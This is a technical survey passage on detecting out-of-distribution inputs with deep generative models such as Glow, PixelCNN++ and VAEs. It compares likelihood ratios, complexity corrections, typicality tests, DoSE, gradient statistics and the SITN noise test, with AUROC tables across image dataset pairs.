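
### Cancelling the background

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, arrived at the ratio through a problem in genomics. A classifier can assign DNA fragments to known bacteria, but they cite estimates that 60–80% of genomic sequences belong to unidentified bacteria. They trained an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time, on DNA from known bacteria and used its likelihood to screen out DNA from other bacteria, but the AUROC was only 0.626.

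"Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection" traces the failure of likelihood on bacterial DNA to GC-content, the percentage of a sequence's bases that are G or C. GC-content ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria and strongly affects the likelihood. A sequence from an unfamiliar bacterium can therefore get a high likelihood because of its overall composition, even if it contains none of the patterns that characterise the known bacteria.

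Their remedy assumes that an input consists of a background part $x_B$ and a semantic part $x_S$, generated independently. With $p_\theta$ the trained model and $p_{\theta_0}$ a model of the background, the score is

$$\mathrm{LLR}(x)=\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta_0}(x)}\approx\log p_\theta(x_S)-\log p_{\theta_0}(x_S),$$

and a low value suggests an OOD input. The background terms cancel only if both models fit the background equally well.

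Ren and colleagues train the second model, which has the same architecture as the first, on a corrupted copy of the training data. To corrupt it, they replace each base or pixel value, with probability $\mu$, by another chosen at random. The noise should destroy meaningful patterns but preserve overall composition. Values of $\mu$ between 0.1 and 0.2 worked well in most of their experiments, sometimes with an added penalty on large weights.

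Choosing $\mu$ requires some kind of OOD data. Ren et al. tuned it on NotMNIST for FashionMNIST→MNIST, on greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 for CIFAR-10→SVHN, and on bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016 for a test on bacteria discovered later. They also show that simulated OOD data can be used when no real examples are available.

With PixelCNN++, the ratio reached 0.997 on FashionMNIST→MNIST and 0.912 on CIFAR-10→SVHN, though one later paper quotes 0.931 for the second pair. The ratio does not work as well with VAEs. In *Likelihood Regret*, Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020) tried it on a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 and got 0.265 on SVHN and 0.470 on images of a single colour. They note that the ratio depends on how differently the two models treat individual pixels, whereas a VAE passes the whole image through a small set of hidden variables and smooths the background.

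A more direct way to model the background is to limit how much of the image the second model uses. *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* trains an ordinary PixelCNN and a local one on the same clean images. The local model predicts each pixel from the 24 preceding pixels within three rows and three columns of it. The score is $\log p_{\text{full}}(x)-\log p_{\text{local}}(x)$, which measures how much the rest of the image improves the prediction. The table gives the average bits per dimension under each model.

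| Training data | Test images | Full model | Local model | Saving of the full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.13 | 2.13 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 3.33 | 3.35 | 0.02 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.78 | 2.89 | 0.11 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.50 | 1.49 | −0.01 |
| FashionMNIST | KMNIST | 2.48 | 2.44 | −0.04 |

Using the distant pixels saves about 400 bits on a CIFAR-10 photograph and almost none on an SVHN house number. The full model learned something about the layout of CIFAR-10 images, but this contributes too little to the raw likelihood to be noticeable there. The difference had an AUROC of 0.969 on CIFAR-10→SVHN, 0.949 on CIFAR-10→CelebA, and 1.000 on both FashionMNIST→MNIST and FashionMNIST→Omniglot.

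The paper reports no pair on which this ratio fails, but it tests only those four pairs, and none of them in reverse. It leaves out CIFAR-100 on the grounds that the two CIFAR datasets contain duplicate classes. The method assumes that OOD images share the local texture of the training data but differ in their larger structure. The window size also matters, because a local model with too large a window becomes a full model, and the difference between the two disappears.

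### A file size in place of a second model

Image compressors exploit much the same regularities as a local model but need no training. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, started from the observation that a model's likelihood closely follows how well an image compresses. When they averaged random noise over increasingly large blocks, until each image was a single colour, the images' likelihood under Glow rose steadily. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and likelihood across a dozen datasets was below −0.9.

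Their score subtracts the compressed size $L(x)$ from the negative log-likelihood, both in bits per dimension:

$$S(x)=-\log_2 p_\theta(x)-L(x).$$

A high score suggests an OOD input. The score is a likelihood ratio if one treats the compressor as a model that assigns probability $2^{-L(x)}$ to an image $x$, where $L(x)$ here is the total number of bits. This means assuming that OOD data can be images of any kind, with simple images more common than complex ones.

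The example below compares a smooth house number with a textured CIFAR-10 photograph, each matching its dataset's averages. The likelihoods come from Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow model, trained on CIFAR-10, and the file sizes from the FLIF compressor, as *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* reports them.

| Bits per dimension | Smooth house number | Textured photograph |
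|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | 2.389 | 3.464 |
| Compressed size | 2.93 | 4.19 |
| Score $S$ | −0.541 | −0.726 |

The model encodes the house number in 1.075 fewer bits per dimension, so raw likelihood ranks it as more normal. But the compressor also encodes it in 1.26 fewer bits per dimension. Subtracting the compressor's code length from the model's gives the house number the higher score by 0.185 bits per dimension, or about 570 bits over the whole image, which correctly ranks it as less normal.

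Serrà and colleagues suggest, as one option, flagging any image with $S>0$, because a general compressor should compress unfamiliar images better than the trained model does. Both scores here are negative, meaning the trained model compresses both images better than the general compressor, so that rule would accept the house number. Setting the threshold from the scores of ID images avoids the problem.

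The result also depends on the compressor. The same source gives average PNG sizes of 5.68 for SVHN and 5.87 for CIFAR-10, a difference too small to offset the higher likelihood the model assigns to SVHN. Yet two groups that re-ran the correction with PNG found that it mostly worked on SVHN. The discrepancy may arise because some PNG encoders compress more thoroughly than others.

With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution (ID) data, Serrà and colleagues used Glow and FLIF to raise the AUROC from 0.083 to 0.950 on SVHN, from 0.621 to 0.863 on CelebA, and from 0.609 to 0.931 on traffic signs. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 0.582 to 0.736 with Glow, but only from 0.526 to 0.535 with PixelCNN++. These figures are somewhat inflated because the ID scores came from training images. When CIFAR-10's own test images were used as the OOD data, the AUROC with Glow was 0.618, when it should have been 0.5.

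*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) extends the idea to diffusion models. Image complexity also strongly affects these models' likelihood bound, through the terms for low levels of added noise.

The correction has a mixed record on VAEs. Xiao and colleagues measured 0.912 on CIFAR-10→SVHN with PNG, but only 0.032 on random noise, which raw likelihood detects perfectly. They attribute the failure to the narrow range of a VAE's likelihoods, but a units error may have contributed. They report an average of 5.98 bits per dimension for uniform noise under the VAE, although the minimum for such noise is 8. The figure would be possible if it were in nats, since 5.98 nats is 8.63 bits. Subtracting a file size in bits from a likelihood in nats would make complex images look too normal, especially noise.

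### A model of images in general

Schirrmeister, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, replaced the compressor with a generative model trained on a broad collection of photographs. They had found that Glow models trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and the broad collection ranked images almost identically, with rank correlations above 0.96. Even when a Glow was restricted to separate 8×8 patches, its rankings correlated with those of the full models at above 0.95.

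Another of their experiments separated texture from content. A Fourier transform splits an image into amplitudes, which record how much the image varies at each scale, and phases, which largely determine the visible shapes. They combined the amplitudes of one image with the phases of another. The result looked like the image that supplied the phases, but its likelihood correlated strongly with that of the image that supplied the amplitudes (above 0.8, compared with less than 0.05 for the image that supplied the phases).

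Likelihood consists mostly of what all these models have in common, so this method subtracts the common part. The score is $\log p_{\text{in}}(x)-\log p_{\text{g}}(x)$, where $p_{\text{in}}$ is the model of the ID data and $p_{\text{g}}$ is a general model trained on a million images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small photographs from the web. To save time, the training of $p_{\text{in}}$ starts from the weights of $p_{\text{g}}$. The same general model can serve for many ID datasets.

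The table gives AUROCs for the likelihood of a Glow trained on the ID data, alone and with each of three second quantities. Unlike the results of Serrà and colleagues, these use held-out ID images. LSUN contains photographs of scenes such as rooms and buildings.

| Pair | Raw likelihood | PNG size | General Glow | General PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10→SVHN | 0.088 | 0.754 | 0.939 | 0.166 |
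| CIFAR-10→CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.573 | 0.668 | 0.534 |
| CIFAR-10→LSUN | 0.693 | 0.836 | 0.892 | 0.168 |
| CIFAR-100→SVHN | 0.103 | 0.684 | 0.874 | 0.183 |
| CIFAR-100→CIFAR-10 | 0.492 | 0.441 | 0.528 | 0.542 |
| SVHN→CIFAR-10 | 0.983 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The last column shows why the two models should share an architecture. PixelCNN++ fits photographs much better than Glow, and its advantage is larger on the CIFAR datasets than on SVHN. Dividing Glow's likelihood by PixelCNN++'s therefore lowers the scores of CIFAR-10 images because Glow fits them less well, and detection falls far below chance on SVHN and LSUN.

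The ratio fails on near-OOD data. Training the general Glow on CIFAR-10 improved its fit to CIFAR-10 only from 3.41 to 3.36 bits per dimension, so the model gained little CIFAR-10-specific knowledge for the ratio to measure. Training it on SVHN improved its fit to SVHN from 2.34 to 2.06, and the detector made almost no errors with SVHN as the ID data.

### Training on known outliers

A broad collection of images can also be used to train the ID model, as Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018). For density models, they add a loss that penalises the model unless it gives ID images a higher log-likelihood than the auxiliary outliers by a set margin. A PixelCNN++ trained this way on CIFAR-10, with Tiny Images as the outliers, scored 0.758 on SVHN, 0.685 on CIFAR-100 and 0.909 on LSUN.

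Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced the margin with a loss built from the ratio itself. For an outlier image $x_g$ it is

$$-\lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\log p_{\text{g}}(x_g)-\log p_{\text{in}}(x_g)}{T}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $T=1000$ and $\lambda=6000$. The loss is small when the general model gives the outlier a much higher likelihood than the ID model does. After this training, even raw likelihood worked on CIFAR-10, with AUROCs of 0.955 on SVHN, 0.849 on CIFAR-100 and 0.949 on LSUN. The ratio did better on SVHN (0.986) and slightly worse on the other two.

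One caveat to the CIFAR-100 result is that the outliers used in training came from Tiny Images, which is also the source of both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Even so, CIFAR-100→CIFAR-10 reached only 0.598 with the ratio, and 0.625 when the general model was also trained to treat in-distribution images as outliers.

A detector that has outliers to train on may not need a generative model. A classifier trained to separate two datasets estimates the ratio of their densities, which the other methods compute from two models. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained one to tell CIFAR-10 from Tiny Images, and it scored 0.93 on SVHN, 0.89 on CIFAR-100 and 0.93 on LSUN. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, it scored 0.70 on CIFAR-10, better than any of their likelihood scores from models trained without class labels, but only 0.73 on SVHN, where the best of those scores was 0.913.

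### Two bounds on the same likelihood

Xiao and colleagues designed likelihood regret for VAEs, on which the background ratio had failed. Let $\mathcal{L}(x;\theta,\tau)$ be the evidence lower bound, with $\theta$ the decoder's parameters and $\tau$ the mean and variance of the Gaussian guess about the hidden variables. The score is

$$\mathrm{LR}(x)=\mathcal{L}(x;\theta^*,\hat\tau(x))-\mathcal{L}(x;\theta^*,\tau^*(x)).$$

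$\tau^*(x)$ is the trained encoder's output, and $\hat\tau(x)$ is the value that maximizes the bound for this particular image. The detector finds $\hat\tau(x)$ by keeping the decoder fixed and adjusting either $\tau$ or the encoder's weights by gradient steps until the bound stops rising. A large increase in the bound suggests an OOD image, because the encoder was not trained on images of that kind.

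The likelihood of the image cancels out of the score, even though Xiao and colleagues describe the score as a likelihood ratio. Each bound equals $\log p_\theta(x)$ minus the divergence between the guess and the true distribution of the hidden variables given $x$. The decoder doesn't change, so $\log p_\theta(x)$ is the same in both bounds, and their difference measures only how much worse the encoder's guess is than the best one. This explains how the score can avoid the bias toward simple images. Their experiments replace each bound with an importance-sampling estimate, which approaches $\log p_\theta(x)$ for either guess as the number of samples grows. With enough samples the regret would vanish, so the score depends on the estimate being imperfect.

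Adjusting only the encoder gave scores of 0.988 on FashionMNIST→MNIST and 0.875 on CIFAR-10→SVHN, where the VAE's raw likelihood had scored 0.201 and 0.193. The method was weaker on CIFAR-10→CelebA (0.714) and CIFAR-10→LSUN (0.691), where the OOD images have textures similar to CIFAR-10's. Adjusting the decoder as well made the method fail, with scores of 0.195 on SVHN and 0.002 on noise, because a decoder can overfit any single image whether or not it is OOD. Computing the regret took under 0.3 seconds per image, about as long as one careful likelihood estimate.

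Havtorn and colleagues compare two bounds without any further training in *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know* (2021). A hierarchical VAE has several layers of hidden variables, with fine detail mostly in the lowest layers. Their score is

$$\mathrm{LLR}^{>k}(x)=\mathcal{L}(x)-\mathcal{L}^{>k}(x).$$

The first term is the usual bound, for which the encoder infers every layer from the image. For the second, the encoder infers only the layers above $k$, and the model generates the lower layers from those. Both terms bound the same likelihood, so the likelihood cancels here too. A large difference means that the upper layers alone describe the image poorly, which suggests that it is OOD. The method assumes that OOD data share low-level detail with the training data and differ in what the upper layers represent. It also requires choosing $k$.

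Glow allows a simpler way to favour high-level features. It sets aside part of its latent code at each of three scales, and the log-likelihood is the sum of the three scales' contributions. Schirrmeister and colleagues used only the contribution of the last and coarsest scale. Across models trained on different datasets, this contribution had an average correlation of only 0.26, compared with 0.99 for the whole likelihood. Without a second model, it scored 0.929 on CIFAR-10→SVHN, close to the general-image ratio's 0.939, but only 0.600 on CIFAR-100.

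### Disagreement between models, and local dimension

Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, take the second quantity from an ensemble. They train several copies of a model from different random starting points and compute

$$\mathrm{WAIC}(x)=\mathbb{E}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)]-\mathrm{Var}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)],$$

with the mean and variance taken over the copies. The name stands for the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion. A low value suggests an OOD input. The assumption is that models trained on the same data agree about familiar images and disagree about unfamiliar ones. The score also depends on the unit of measurement, because switching from nats per image to bits per dimension shrinks the variance far more than the mean.

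The published AUROCs were 1.000 on CIFAR-10→SVHN and 0.766 on FashionMNIST→MNIST. Bomatter and colleagues repeated the method in 2026 with five flow-matching models and got 0.332 on CIFAR-10→SVHN. The variances they plotted for CIFAR-10 and SVHN overlapped heavily, so the second term did little to separate the two datasets. They suspect that flow-matching models give much more stable likelihoods than the original Glow models. If so, improving the generative model removed the disagreement between models that the detector relied on.

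Kamkari and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, combine likelihood with local intrinsic dimension (LID), roughly the number of independent directions in which an image can vary and still be plausible under the model. If there are few such directions, the region around the image has so little volume that it holds almost no probability, however high the density. The detector therefore accepts an image only if it passes two thresholds:

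$$\log p_\theta(x)\ge a\quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{LID}(x)\ge b.$$

A blank grey square would pass the likelihood test but fail the complexity test. An OOD image that is as likely and as complex as the training data passes both, so the method helps little when two datasets differ mainly in content.

The detector estimates the dimension for a flow from the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how each pixel value changes with each latent variable. For a CIFAR-10 image, this matrix is 3,072 by 3,072, with about 9.4 million entries. Bomatter and colleagues consider the calculation feasible for restricted flows such as Glow, but think it takes far too much computation for flow matching.

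### How a repair on one pair damages another

Serrà and colleagues trained their models on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST. Bomatter and colleagues also tested the complexity correction on models trained on SVHN and CelebA. They measured complexity by PNG size and used the same flow-matching models as for raw likelihood.

| Pair | Raw likelihood | Complexity correction | WAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10→SVHN | 0.105 | 0.782 | 0.332 |
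| CIFAR-10→CelebA | 0.496 | 0.615 | 0.450 |
| SVHN→CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.729 | 0.745 |
| SVHN→CelebA | 0.999 | 0.884 | 0.736 |
| CelebA→CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.224 | 0.609 |
| CelebA→SVHN | 0.179 | 0.077 | 0.449 |

The complexity correction improved both results for the CIFAR-10 model and worsened the other four. Raw likelihood averaged 0.58 over the six pairs, and each of the corrections averaged 0.55. A test on CIFAR-10→SVHN alone would have shown a large improvement from the complexity correction.

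The losses on SVHN→CIFAR-10 and SVHN→CelebA follow from the formula. A model trained on SVHN gives photographs low likelihood partly because they are more complex than house numbers. The correction discounts an image's low likelihood to the extent that the image is hard to compress, so it removes evidence that correctly marked the photographs as out-of-distribution. Schirrmeister and colleagues found nearly the same loss on SVHN→CIFAR-10 with Glow, from 0.983 to 0.744.

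The same effect is stronger for CelebA→CIFAR-10. In 73% of random pairs, the face model needed more bits for the CIFAR-10 photograph than for the face. But in 78% of pairs, it saved more bits over PNG on the photograph. PNG must usually have needed more extra bits for the photograph than the model did, so the correction counted the unfamiliar photographs' extra bits as complexity.

CelebA→SVHN is harder to explain, since house numbers are the simple images the correction was meant to catch. An AUROC of 0.077 means that in about 92% of pairs of a face and a house number, the face model saved more bits over PNG on the house number. Faces shrunk to 32×32 pixels may be so smooth that PNG compresses house numbers no better than faces, which would leave no difference in complexity to correct for. Subtracting the file size can also remove much of the variation within each dataset, so any remaining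 gap between the datasets separates their images more cleanly, here in the wrong order. Bomatter and colleagues report the failure but do not trace its cause.

For any ratio of this kind, the average lead of ID images over OOD images is

$$\big(\text{average bits saved on ID images}\big)-\big(\text{average bits saved on OOD images}\big).$$

The correction cancels each dataset's entropy, which removes the built-in advantage of simple data. The corrected score still depends on how well the second model fits each dataset. PNG compresses some kinds of image much better than others, for reasons unrelated to whether they are in distribution. A second model with the same architecture as the first, trained on a broad range of images, has strengths and weaknesses closer to the first model's, which may be why the general Glow improved results on all six pairs in Schirrmeister and colleagues' table.

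### What each method needs

Some of these requirements rule out a method in practice. Good compressors exist for photographs but not for every kind of data, and a broad collection of outliers is easier to find for web images than for specialised ones.

| Method | Second model | Compressor | Outlier data | Training at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background-model ratio | Yes, trained on corrupted ID data | No | Real or simulated, to tune the corruption | No |
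| Local-model ratio | Yes, trained on ID data with a small window | No | No | No |
| Complexity correction | No | Yes | No | No |
| General-image ratio | Yes, reusable across ID datasets | No | A broad image collection | No |
| Outlier training with a margin | No | No | Yes | No |
| Outlier training with the ratio loss | Yes, the general-image model | No | Yes | No |
| Likelihood regret | No, but the first must be a VAE | No | No | Yes, for every image |
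| Ratio across latent levels | No, but the first must be a hierarchical VAE | No | No | No |
| Last-scale likelihood | No, but the first must be a multi-scale flow | No | No | No |
| WAIC | Yes, usually four more copies of the first | No | No | No |
| Likelihood with local intrinsic dimension | No, but each image needs a Jacobian | No | No | No |

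## Testing whether an input's statistics are typical

A detector based on raw likelihood never rejects an image for being too likely, so it accepts a blank grey square. A statistic-based score measures how far some quantity lies from its usual value on ID data, in either direction. Under the Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the grey square lies 2.797 bits per dimension below the training images' average and random noise lies 12.387 above it, so both look abnormal. The quantity can be the likelihood, one of its terms, its gradient, or the noise that a flow maps the image to.

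### The typicality test

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, applied this idea to the likelihood. For a batch of $B$ images, their statistic is

$$\hat\epsilon=\left|-\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\log p(x_b;\theta)-\hat H\right|,$$

where $\hat H$ is an estimate of the model's entropy. A large value suggests that the whole batch is OOD. For a single image the statistic is simply $|-\log p(x;\theta)-\hat H|$.

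The estimate $\hat H$ is the average negative log-likelihood of the training images. Nalisnick and colleagues also tried averaging over images generated by the model, which is closer to the definition of entropy, but this usually worked no better and sometimes much worse. With Glow trained on FashionMNIST, the generated-image average flagged no batches of 10 or 25 NotMNIST letters, while the training-set average flagged 69% of the batches of 10 and 100% of the batches of 25. So in practice the test compares new images with the training images, and it can succeed even if the model's typical set is wrong.

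To set the threshold, the procedure draws 50 random batches of size $B$ from 5,000 held-out ID images, computes $\hat\epsilon$ for each, and takes the 99th percentile. Each batch size needs its own threshold because averages over larger batches vary less.

### Why a batch is easier to detect than one image

Suppose the log-likelihoods of ID and OOD images both follow Gaussians with the same standard deviation, and their means are one standard deviation apart. A two-sided test with a 1% false-alarm rate rejects values more than 2.58 standard deviations from the ID mean, which catches only about 6% of single OOD images. Averaging over batches of 25 images leaves the gap between the means unchanged but makes the standard deviation five times smaller. The gap is then five standard deviations, and the test catches 99% of OOD batches.

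The table compares this calculation with the share of OOD batches that Nalisnick and colleagues detected using Glow. False alarms on ID batches were 1–2% throughout.

| Batch size | Calculation above | FashionMNIST→NotMNIST | FashionMNIST→MNIST | CIFAR-10→SVHN | ImageNet→CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | 12% | 8% | 14% | 42% | 2% |
| 10 | 72% | 69% | 100% | 100% | 20% |
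| 25 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 74% |

An ordinary t-test on the likelihoods did about as well, flagging 44% of SVHN batches of two. Most of the test's power therefore comes from averaging rather than from how it sets the threshold.

Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, express the effect of batch size as a bound. The probability that a batch of ID images lies more than $\epsilon$ from the true entropy is at most

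$$\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\left(D_{KL}(P\|M)^2+\frac1B\operatorname{Var}_P[\log p_\theta(x)]\right),$$

with $P$ the ID distribution and $M$ the model. For a perfect model of a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the divergence is zero and the variance is 1,536. Guaranteeing at most 1% false alarms by this bound takes a margin of 392 nats for one image and 78 for a batch of 25. A larger batch shrinks only the variance term, so it can't compensate for a model that fits poorly.

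Averaging helps much less when the batch is mixed. If only five of the 25 images in the example above are OOD, the average moves a fifth as much, and the detection rate falls back to about 6%. Averaging also doesn't help when OOD and in-distribution inputs have the same average likelihood. PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST gives NotMNIST almost the same distribution of likelihoods as FashionMNIST, and the test flagged 1% of NotMNIST batches at every size in the table. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches of 150. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute this to CIFAR-10 being a subset of CIFAR-100, but the two datasets share no classes, and a simpler explanation is that their likelihoods are nearly the same.

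Large batches can also expose errors in the model. Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured this effect with probabilistic circuits, networks of sums and products in which every node is a distribution over some of the variables. Their test compares a batch's average likelihood at many nodes with the averages implied by the circuit. They can compute the implied averages exactly, so the test needs no held-out ID data.

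The experiments used tabular data and pairs of MNIST digits, with one digit as in-distribution and the other as OOD. They did not include the dataset pairs discussed here. The MNIST results below are for digits shrunk to 7×7 pixels and an intended false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Batch size | OOD batches flagged: circuit test | OOD batches flagged: typicality | ID batches flagged: circuit test | ID batches flagged: typicality |
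|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.9% | 62.4% | 9.9% | 8.5% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 94.4% | 7.8% | 12.2% |
| 100 | 100% | 98.0% | 8.1% | 18.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 98.7% | 17.8% | 57.4% |

At the full 28×28 resolution, the circuit test wrongly flagged 82.3% of in-distribution batches of 1,000 images. Real digits differ slightly from the distribution the circuit learned, and a large enough batch makes any such difference detectable. Both tests in this experiment used only the circuit to define what was typical. The 2019 typicality test used real held-out images to set its threshold, and its false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10 stayed at 1% for batches of 2, 10 and 25 images.

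### Density-of-states estimation

Glow trained on CelebA gives CIFAR-10 images nearly the same likelihoods as faces. Nalisnick and colleagues called such cases a fundamental limitation of the likelihoods these models produce. A flow's likelihood has two terms, the latent density and the log-determinant. Morningstar and colleagues point out that the likelihood can look ordinary when one term is unusually low and the other unusually high. When they plotted the two terms against each other, the CIFAR-10 images were clearly separate from the faces.

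Their method, DoSE, therefore checks several statistics. For Glow these are the log-likelihood and its two terms. For a VAE there are five:

- the cross-entropy between the encoder's output and the prior
- the entropy of the encoder's output
- the divergence between the encoder's output and the prior
- the expected log-likelihood of the image given the hidden variables
- an importance-sampling estimate of the log-likelihood

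DoSE uses a kernel density estimator (KDE) to fit a smooth one-dimensional density to each statistic's values on the training images. It scores a new image by summing the log densities of the image's statistics, and a low sum suggests that the image is OOD. Nobody has to decide in advance whether a high or a low value of a statistic is suspicious.

Adding the logarithms treats the statistics as independent, but in Glow they are dependent because one is the sum of the other two. A second version replaces the KDEs with a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around the training values of all the statistics together. The table gives the original single-image AUROCs, with a VAE for FashionMNIST and Glow for the other pairs.

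| Pair | Typicality | DoSE with KDE | DoSE with SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10→SVHN | 0.870 | 0.973 | 0.955 |
| CIFAR-10→CelebA | 0.848 | 0.976 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10→CIFAR-100 | 0.548 | 0.569 | 0.571 |
| SVHN→CIFAR-10 | 0.970 | 0.988 | 0.962 |
| CelebA→CIFAR-10 | 0.634 | 0.861 | 0.949 |
| FashionMNIST→MNIST | 0.901 | 0.998 | 0.997 |

DoSE was close to chance on CIFAR-100 and on upside-down CIFAR-10 photographs (0.533 with KDE). The CIFAR-10 model's CelebA result warrants some caution because raw likelihood scored 0.914 on that pair, compared with 0.496 in Bomatter and colleagues' experiments. The way the images were prepared may have made the test easier, or Glow may behave differently there.

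### Scores from the gradient of the likelihood

A generative model also gives the gradient of an image's log-likelihood with respect to the model's parameters. After training, these gradients average close to zero over the training images. A large gradient for a new image means that one more training step on it would change the model a lot, just as adding an outlier changes a fitted regression line.

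Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022), in *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*, measure the gradient's size with a classical statistic, Rao's score:

$$S(x)=\nabla\ell(\theta)^{\top}I(\theta)^{-1}\nabla\ell(\theta).$$

Here $\ell$ is the log-likelihood of the new data, and the Fisher information matrix $I$ describes how large the gradients usually are and how they vary together. A neural network's matrix is far too large to invert, so the method replaces it with a diagonal approximation or the identity matrix. Other classical tests would require fitting a model to each new image. Bergamin and colleagues tried to approximate this with a few gradient steps, but the updates were unstable.

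They combine the score with typicality because the two can fail on different data. For a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions whose only parameters are its means, the score statistic for a batch is the squared length of the sum of its points. Two identical points at the typical distance from the centre have a typicality statistic of zero, but their score is 12,288, twice the 6,144 expected of independent draws. Two points at the centre have a score of zero, which looks normal, but a typicality statistic of 1,536, where independent draws would usually give less than 60. With a single point, both statistics depend only on its distance from the centre, so in single-image detection the score can add information only if the model is richer than this one.

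To combine the tests, Bergamin and colleagues convert each statistic to a p-value, the share of held-out ID images with a value at least as large. Fisher's method then adds them up:

$$X^2=-2\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln p_j.$$

If the $k$ tests are independent, $X^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $2k$ degrees of freedom on ID data. P-values of 0.03 and 0.04 combine to about 0.009, so a detector with a 1% threshold would flag an image that neither test would flag alone at that threshold. But tests on the same image are rarely independent. If two tests always gave the same p-value, a combined test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate would have a rate of about 9%.

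Bergamin and colleagues report that the combination detects OOD data more accurately overall than the separate tests, and that it is competitive with methods designed for one kind of model. P-values also let someone screening a large dataset apply standard corrections that limit the share of false alarms among the flagged images.

*Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* computes the squared length of the gradient in each layer and estimates the joint density of these lengths on ID data, much as DoSE does with its statistics. It keeps the layers separate because a few of them would dominate a single total and hide differences in the rest. In the paper's Glow model, which has 1,353 layers, the size of the gradient differs between layers by orders of magnitude. The method beat the typicality test for most of the models and dataset pairs in the paper.

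Gradients also have a theoretical advantage over typicality, because they don't depend on how the image is encoded. Converting 20 CIFAR-10 images from RGB to HSV shifted their likelihoods by 0.18 to 1.76 bits per dimension. That spread is wider than Glow's average gap of 1.075 between CIFAR-10 and SVHN, so the conversion could change which images a typicality test flags.

### Signal in the Noise

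Signal in the Noise (SITN), a method from Bomatter and colleagues, gets a large sample from a single image. It runs a flow-matching model backwards to turn an image $x$ into a noise vector $z$. For a 32×32 colour image, $z$ has 3,072 values. If the model is accurate and the image is ID, these values should look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian.

This sample is large enough to reveal small deviations. The standard deviation of 3,072 draws from a standard Gaussian rarely differs from 1 by more than 0.03, so a noise vector with a standard deviation of 0.9 is clearly abnormal. The detector also skips the divergence calculation needed to compute a likelihood.

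The latent density captures little of this, because it depends only on the distance of $z$ from the centre. In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues tried a test based on that distance alone. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged 35% of 25-image SVHN batches. SITN instead tests whether the values of $z$ follow the right distribution and whether they are independent.

The Anderson–Darling statistic covers the distribution. It compares $\hat F(t)$, the share of the $D$ values of $z$ that are at most $t$, with $\Phi(t)$, the share expected from a standard Gaussian:

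$$S_{AD}=D\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\frac{\left(\hat F(t)-\Phi(t)\right)^2}{\Phi(t)\left(1-\Phi(t)\right)}\,\varphi(t)\,dt,$$

where $\varphi$ is the Gaussian's density. The denominator gives extra weight to differences in the tails. The statistic grows when the values have the wrong mean, the wrong variance or the wrong shape of distribution. It ignores their positions, so shuffling the values of $z$ would leave it unchanged.

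The test of independence uses those positions. A Fourier transform gives the power of $z$ at each frequency, and the statistic is the standard deviation of these powers divided by their mean:

$$S_{CV}=\frac{\sigma_{PSD}}{\mu_{PSD}}.$$

For independent Gaussian noise the expected ratio is 1. A regular pattern concentrates power at a few frequencies and raises the ratio, up to $\sqrt{3071}\approx 55$ if all the power is at one of the 3,072 frequencies. The statistic detects only correlations between positions, so it can miss other forms of dependence. It is also unaffected by the overall scale of $z$, which the Anderson–Darling statistic covers.

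Theory doesn't guarantee that OOD images will fail these tests. Rotating the noise space of a perfect flow gives another perfect flow, but can change both statistics for an OOD image. SITN relies on trained networks leaving visible traces of unfamiliar images in the noise, which Bomatter and colleagues show they often do. For example, some house numbers leave checkerboard-like patterns.

### Combining the statistics and limiting false alarms

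SITN converts an image's Anderson–Darling and spectral statistics to quantiles among held-out ID images and uses the larger quantile as the score, so one clearly abnormal statistic is enough to produce a high score. For example, if an image's Anderson–Darling statistic exceeds that of 70% of the held-out images and its spectral statistic exceeds that of 99%, its score is 0.99.

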